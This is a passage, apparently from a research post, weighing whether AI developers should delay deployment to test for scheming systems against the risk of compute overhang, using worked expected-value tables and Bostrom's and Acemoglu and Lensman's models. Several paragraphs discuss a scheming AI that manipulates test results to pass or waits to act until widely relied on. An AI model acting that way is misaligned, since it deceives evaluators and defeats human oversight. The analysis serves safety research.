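Now suppose that overhang adds a risk r that a safe system will still cause a catastrophe costing 900, for example because the world had no time to prepare for such a large step. Each such catastrophe turns a gain of 90 into a loss of 900, a difference of 990. If p is the chance of scheming, f the share of safe systems that wrongly fail and c the share of schemers the test catches, waiting and deploying only after a pass is worth

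(1 − p)(1 − f)(90 − 990r) − 900p(1 − c).

If the chance of scheming is 5%, each percentage point of added risk reduces the gain from waiting by about 8.5, so about 1.1 points would cancel it. The table repeats the calculation for other chances of scheming. Its last two columns show how much added risk, or how low a catch rate, would cancel the gain if nothing else changed.

| Chance of scheming | Catch rate | Best immediate choice | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting | Break-even added risk | Break-even catch rate |
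|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | Deploy (90) | 80.1 | −9.9 | None | None |
| 5% | 60% | Deploy (50) | 58.95 | 8.95 | 1.1 points | 40% |
| 10% | 60% | Deploy or shelve (0) | 36.9 | 36.9 | 4.6 points | 19% |
| 20% | 60% | Shelve (0) | 0 | 0 | None | None |
| 20% | 90% | Shelve (0) | 46.8 | 46.8 | 6.6 points | 64% |

At 1%, waiting is worse than deploying immediately, even without overhang. A system that failed the test would still be more likely to be safe than to be a schemer, and deploying it would still be worth more than shelving it. The developer would therefore deploy whatever the result, and the year spent waiting would be wasted. Even a perfect test would raise the value of waiting only to 89.1, which is less than the value of deploying immediately.

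At 20%, a test with a 60% catch rate is too weak to help. A system that passed would still be so dangerous that deploying it would be worth −7.2 on average, counted over all possible results, so the developer would shelve it whether it passed or failed. Overhang doesn't matter unless the test improves. With a 90% catch rate, a pass would justify deployment, and overhang would have to add 6.6 points of risk to cancel the gain.

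Waiting for the 60% test is better than either deploying now or shelving the system if the chance of scheming is between about 3.4% and 18.4%. The gain from waiting is largest at 10%, where deploying now has an expected value of zero.

If the probability of scheming is below 10%, enough added risk from overhang is a reason to deploy now. Above 10%, deploying now is worse than never deploying, so added risk that cancels the gain from waiting is a reason to shelve the system. Someone who thinks scheming is fairly likely therefore can't use this calculation to argue for hurrying, unless shelving the system would also do harm, as it could if a rival would deploy something equally dangerous.

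### What overhang would have to do

Overhang doesn't automatically add risk. If hazard rises in proportion to the speed of progress, faster catch-up adds none. But if hazard rises with the square of speed, catching up at three times the normal speed would add roughly 1.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe over a stretch of progress that would normally carry about a 0.55% risk.

Outdated evidence could by itself cancel the gain from waiting. At a 5% chance of scheming, waiting loses its advantage over deploying now if the share of schemers the test catches falls from 60% to 40% among the stronger systems that developers actually deploy. If it fell to 30%, waiting would be worth 45.45, less than deploying now.

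The two losses can also combine. If the catch rate fell from 60% to 50%, half the gain would be gone, and about 0.5 points of added risk would cancel the rest.

Some of the example's assumptions may make waiting look worse than it is. The developer uses the year only to learn about the system, but safety research could also make the system less likely to scheme. If research lowered the chance from 5% to 4%, waiting would be worth another 4.41, enough to offset about half a point of added risk. The example also gives a failed system no value, though the developer might repair it and test it again.

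Other assumptions in the example favour waiting. If the developer could recall half of all schemers before they did any harm, the average loss from a schemer would be 450. Deploying now would then be worth 72.5 and waiting 67.95, so the developer should deploy and rely on the recall. The example also leaves out what a developer learns from operating a system, though this learning probably matters more for common faults than for scheming.

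### How long to wait

One year may be the wrong length of time to wait. Suppose the test catches 40% of schemers after three months, 60% after a year and 70% after two years. Suppose also that a safe system loses 10 in value for each year of delay, and that overhang adds one percentage point of risk a year. At a 5% chance of scheming, the values are as follows.

| Length of wait | Catch rate | Value without overhang | Value with overhang |
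|---|---|---|---|
| None | No test | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 3 months | 40% | 56.4 | 54.2 |
| 1 year | 60% | 59.0 | 50.5 |
| 2 years | 70% | 54.9 | 38.1 |

A year is the best of these waits if there is no overhang, but overhang shortens the best wait to three months. The added risk would have to reach about three percentage points a year to cancel the gain from waiting three months.

A short wait helps only if it brings useful evidence. If the test caught 10% of schemers after three months, a failure would not change the decision, and the wait would lose about 2.4. A developer in that position should wait longer or not at all.

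### Bostrom's models of timing

The worked example has one system and one test, but Bostrom's 2026 models cover the whole period before the launch of superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who can have a risky operation now or wait for a more skilled surgeon while the disease continues.

In his basic model, people die at a constant rate m₀ until the launch. He sets this rate at 1/40 a year, because the average person has about 40 years left to live. After a successful launch it falls to m₁, or 1/1,400 a year, close to the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. The chance that the launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety work advances. If r is the continuous rate of this fall, the wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

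t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 8.1 months. At first, safety work lowers the risk by about 2.1 percentage points a year, while ordinary deaths during each year of waiting do as much harm as about 1.9 points of launch risk, and the two become equal after eight months.

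Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. When progress is fast, researchers soon remove most of the danger. When it is very slow, waiting causes more deaths than it is likely to prevent. Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and progress is slow but still useful.

Bostrom lists overhang among the possible side effects of a pause but doesn't include it in these equations, where launch risk only falls with time. To see how much overhang would matter, we can add a fixed amount to the launch risk for each year of waiting. The last column below gives the amount that would make an immediate launch best.

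| Initial risk | Yearly fall from safety work | Bostrom's best wait | Added risk per year that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 6.8 months | 1.2 points |
| 20% | 10% | 8.1 months | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 11.9 points |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 4.1 points |

Two waits of similar length can therefore differ greatly in how much overhang it would take to outweigh their benefit. The 8.1-month wait has little net benefit even without overhang, so almost any added risk cancels it out. If safety work halves the risk every year, even a serious overhang may not justify an immediate launch.

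The best wait of 8.1 months also depends on how people value their lives. It rises to 2.6 years if they discount future years by 3% a year. If they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, the best choice is to launch immediately. If they also value extra years less when they already expect a long life, the best wait is 1.1 years.

### Pausing after the system exists

Bostrom's later models drop the assumption that safety work advances at a steady rate. Before the dangerous system exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, they can study it directly and perhaps use it to speed up their work, so he expects a burst of progress followed by diminishing returns.

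In one scenario, the system already exists and safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. An initial risk of 20% would fall to about 14% after 3.6 months and 10.5% after 16 months. Five more years would lower it only to about 8%.

Most of the benefit therefore comes early, and the best pause is usually short. In this scenario it lasts 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5%, and about 16 months for a risk of 20% or 50%. It extends to 6.3 years only when the risk is 80% or more.

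If the decision-maker can also speed up the earlier stage, doing so is often worthwhile. Suppose the system is five years away, the initial risk is 20%, and safety work until then lowers the risk by 5% a year. Bostrom's best plan, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system at once if possible, then pause for 16 months. The launch comes 3.7 years sooner than it would have otherwise.

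This plan would leave fewer years for chips to accumulate before the system exists, which is what people who worry about surplus hardware want. But chips would still accumulate during the 16-month pause, and the model doesn't account for the added danger. The closest variant doubles the ordinary death rate once the system exists, for example because weaker AI makes new weapons easier to build. The best pause for a 20% risk then falls from 16 months to 6.6. But that danger arises during the pause, whereas an overhang causes trouble when the pause ends.

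### Letting the tests decide

Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who doesn't know how dangerous the system is. Its initial chance of causing a catastrophe could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely. The decision-maker runs a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system's chance of failing a test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. After each result, the decision-maker updates the probabilities and chooses whether to launch or keep waiting.

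These tests are good at exposing very dangerous systems but poor at telling a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Still, if the underlying danger didn't change, one pass would lower the average risk across the seven possibilities from 50% to about 20%, and a second would lower it to about 12%.

The best policy has no fixed launch date. In the scenario where the system already exists, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If later safety work is twice as fast, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.23 years and raises the risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing is still better overall in that case, because the decision-maker doesn't keep delaying a system that has repeatedly passed its tests.

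This relation between danger and test results may not hold for a schemer. A schemer with a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe might pass nearly every test, and a developer following the policy would then launch early because of results the system had manipulated. Before using a policy like this for scheming, a developer would need independent evidence, such as trials with models deliberately trained to deceive, that dangerous systems fail the tests more often than safe ones.

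Overhang would also change how the decision-maker should respond to a failed test. In Bostrom's model, another year of safety work always makes the launch safer, so a failure is a reason to keep working. If waiting also added risk, a series of failures might leave the decision-maker with no good time to launch.

### Whose losses count

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. Much of the harm of waiting is therefore that some of them will die of ordinary causes in the meantime, and it doesn't count as a loss if future generations never exist. Under this standard, a chance of a much longer life can justify even a high risk of catastrophe.

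Critics on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper objected that this choice largely determines the answer. One pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think this standard is correct all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. He had set aside an analysis focused on humanity's long-term survival.

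The best time to launch depends greatly on the standard used. Suppose again that safety work lowers a 20% launch risk by 10% a year. Under Bostrom's basic model, people should launch when the risk falls to about 18.6%. Now suppose that only humanity's survival counts, a successful launch would secure it, and the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year. The best time to launch is then after 29 years, when the risk has fallen to about 0.9%.

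Counting future generations strengthens the case for waiting longer, but a longer wait also gives an overhang more time to build. People who care most about the distant future have the most to gain from safety research, but they also have the most reason to prevent a long delay from ending in a sudden jump in capabilities.

### Why faster technology can call for slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) finds that faster improvement in AI can reduce the losses from delay, though one might expect it to increase them.

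In one model, each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, in which case a disaster arrives at an unknown time and some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it becomes that none will happen. For example, suppose society initially puts the probability of an eventual disaster at 50%, and a disaster that is coming has about a 10% chance of arriving each year. After ten years without one, that probability falls to about 27%. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where harm would be smallest, then speed up adoption as confidence grows.

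Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster growth makes an irreversible mistake worse. Suppose a trapped sector's net loss starts at one unit a year, and society discounts the future at 5% a year. The present value of the loss is about 33 units if it grows by 2% a year (1/(0.05 − 0.02)), and 100 units if it grows by 4%. Faster growth also makes a short delay less important compared with the technology's long-term benefits.

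The result depends on the damage exceeding the benefit after a disaster. It may also not hold at first, because faster growth soon gives the new technology a bigger advantage over the old one, which is a reason to adopt it. But after some date, a higher growth rate always means fewer sectors should be using it.

This undermines the simple argument that delay is never worthwhile when progress is rapid. It doesn't refute the overhang objection, because in the model the technology keeps improving while society delays using it, so no compute overhang builds up. Society does adopt a stronger and potentially more harmful technology later, but the model doesn't include any extra danger from adopting it in one large step.

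Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, which is also optimistic if the risk is scheming. A scheming AI might wait to act until many sectors depended on it, so years without incident under low adoption would be almost no evidence of what it would do later.

They also find that companies can adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. The same would happen in the worked example if a developer counted only a third of the 900 loss. Even at a 5% chance of scheming, it would value deploying now at 80 and waiting at about 71, so it would deploy a year too early by the public's standard, with or without an overhang.

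### Short waits

Developers can largely avoid the harm from overhang if they wait only a few months. Effective compute usually doubles in about three months, and a pause would normally build up less growth than that. If researchers can learn most of what they need in that time, they can wait with little risk of a large jump in capability.

A developer can further reduce the downside of waiting by deploying the same system it tested, so that its evidence is still current. Lifting a longer restriction in steps can also limit the added risk.

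A leading developer might pause briefly on its own by using up part of its lead. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. Ending then also keeps the overhang small. But he notes that current leads are only a few months, so the developer may have to end the pause before the evidence is good enough.

### Early and late pauses

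Pausing training before the dangerous system exists gives researchers more time, but they have to study weaker substitutes. In the worked example, waiting one year would be worth 8.95 more than deploying now if the test were applied to the actual system, but it would be a mistake if the test lost half its power on the later system.

Bostrom adds a political cost. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would be more useful.

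A late pause avoids much of the problem with outdated evidence, but ending it may be more dangerous. In the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, AI research with the strongest models is ten times as fast as with the first models in the period, for the same amount of compute. A developer that paused near the end of the period could therefore advance very quickly if it broke its own rule. The delay itself adds to the overhang only through the chips that accumulate and any methods that researchers find if they are allowed to keep looking. So a late pause should cover internal capability research as well as deployment.

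Accumulated chips could also make an early pause more useful. In the same study, compute quadruples in a year, so a laboratory that waits a year can follow its original development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. In the study's main scenario, a policy of this kind leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, even if safety research is only just productive enough to meet the study's risk limit and deadline. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years.

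This works only if the laboratory keeps to its original pace when it resumes, instead of using the extra chips to catch up.

An early pause may also be the only way to develop some tests in time. Methods for reading a model's internal computations could take years to mature, far longer than a developer is likely to hold back a finished system. In the worked example, with a 20% chance of scheming, a late pause is worthless if the available test catches only 60% of schemers, but worth 46.8 if earlier research has raised the catch rate to 90%.
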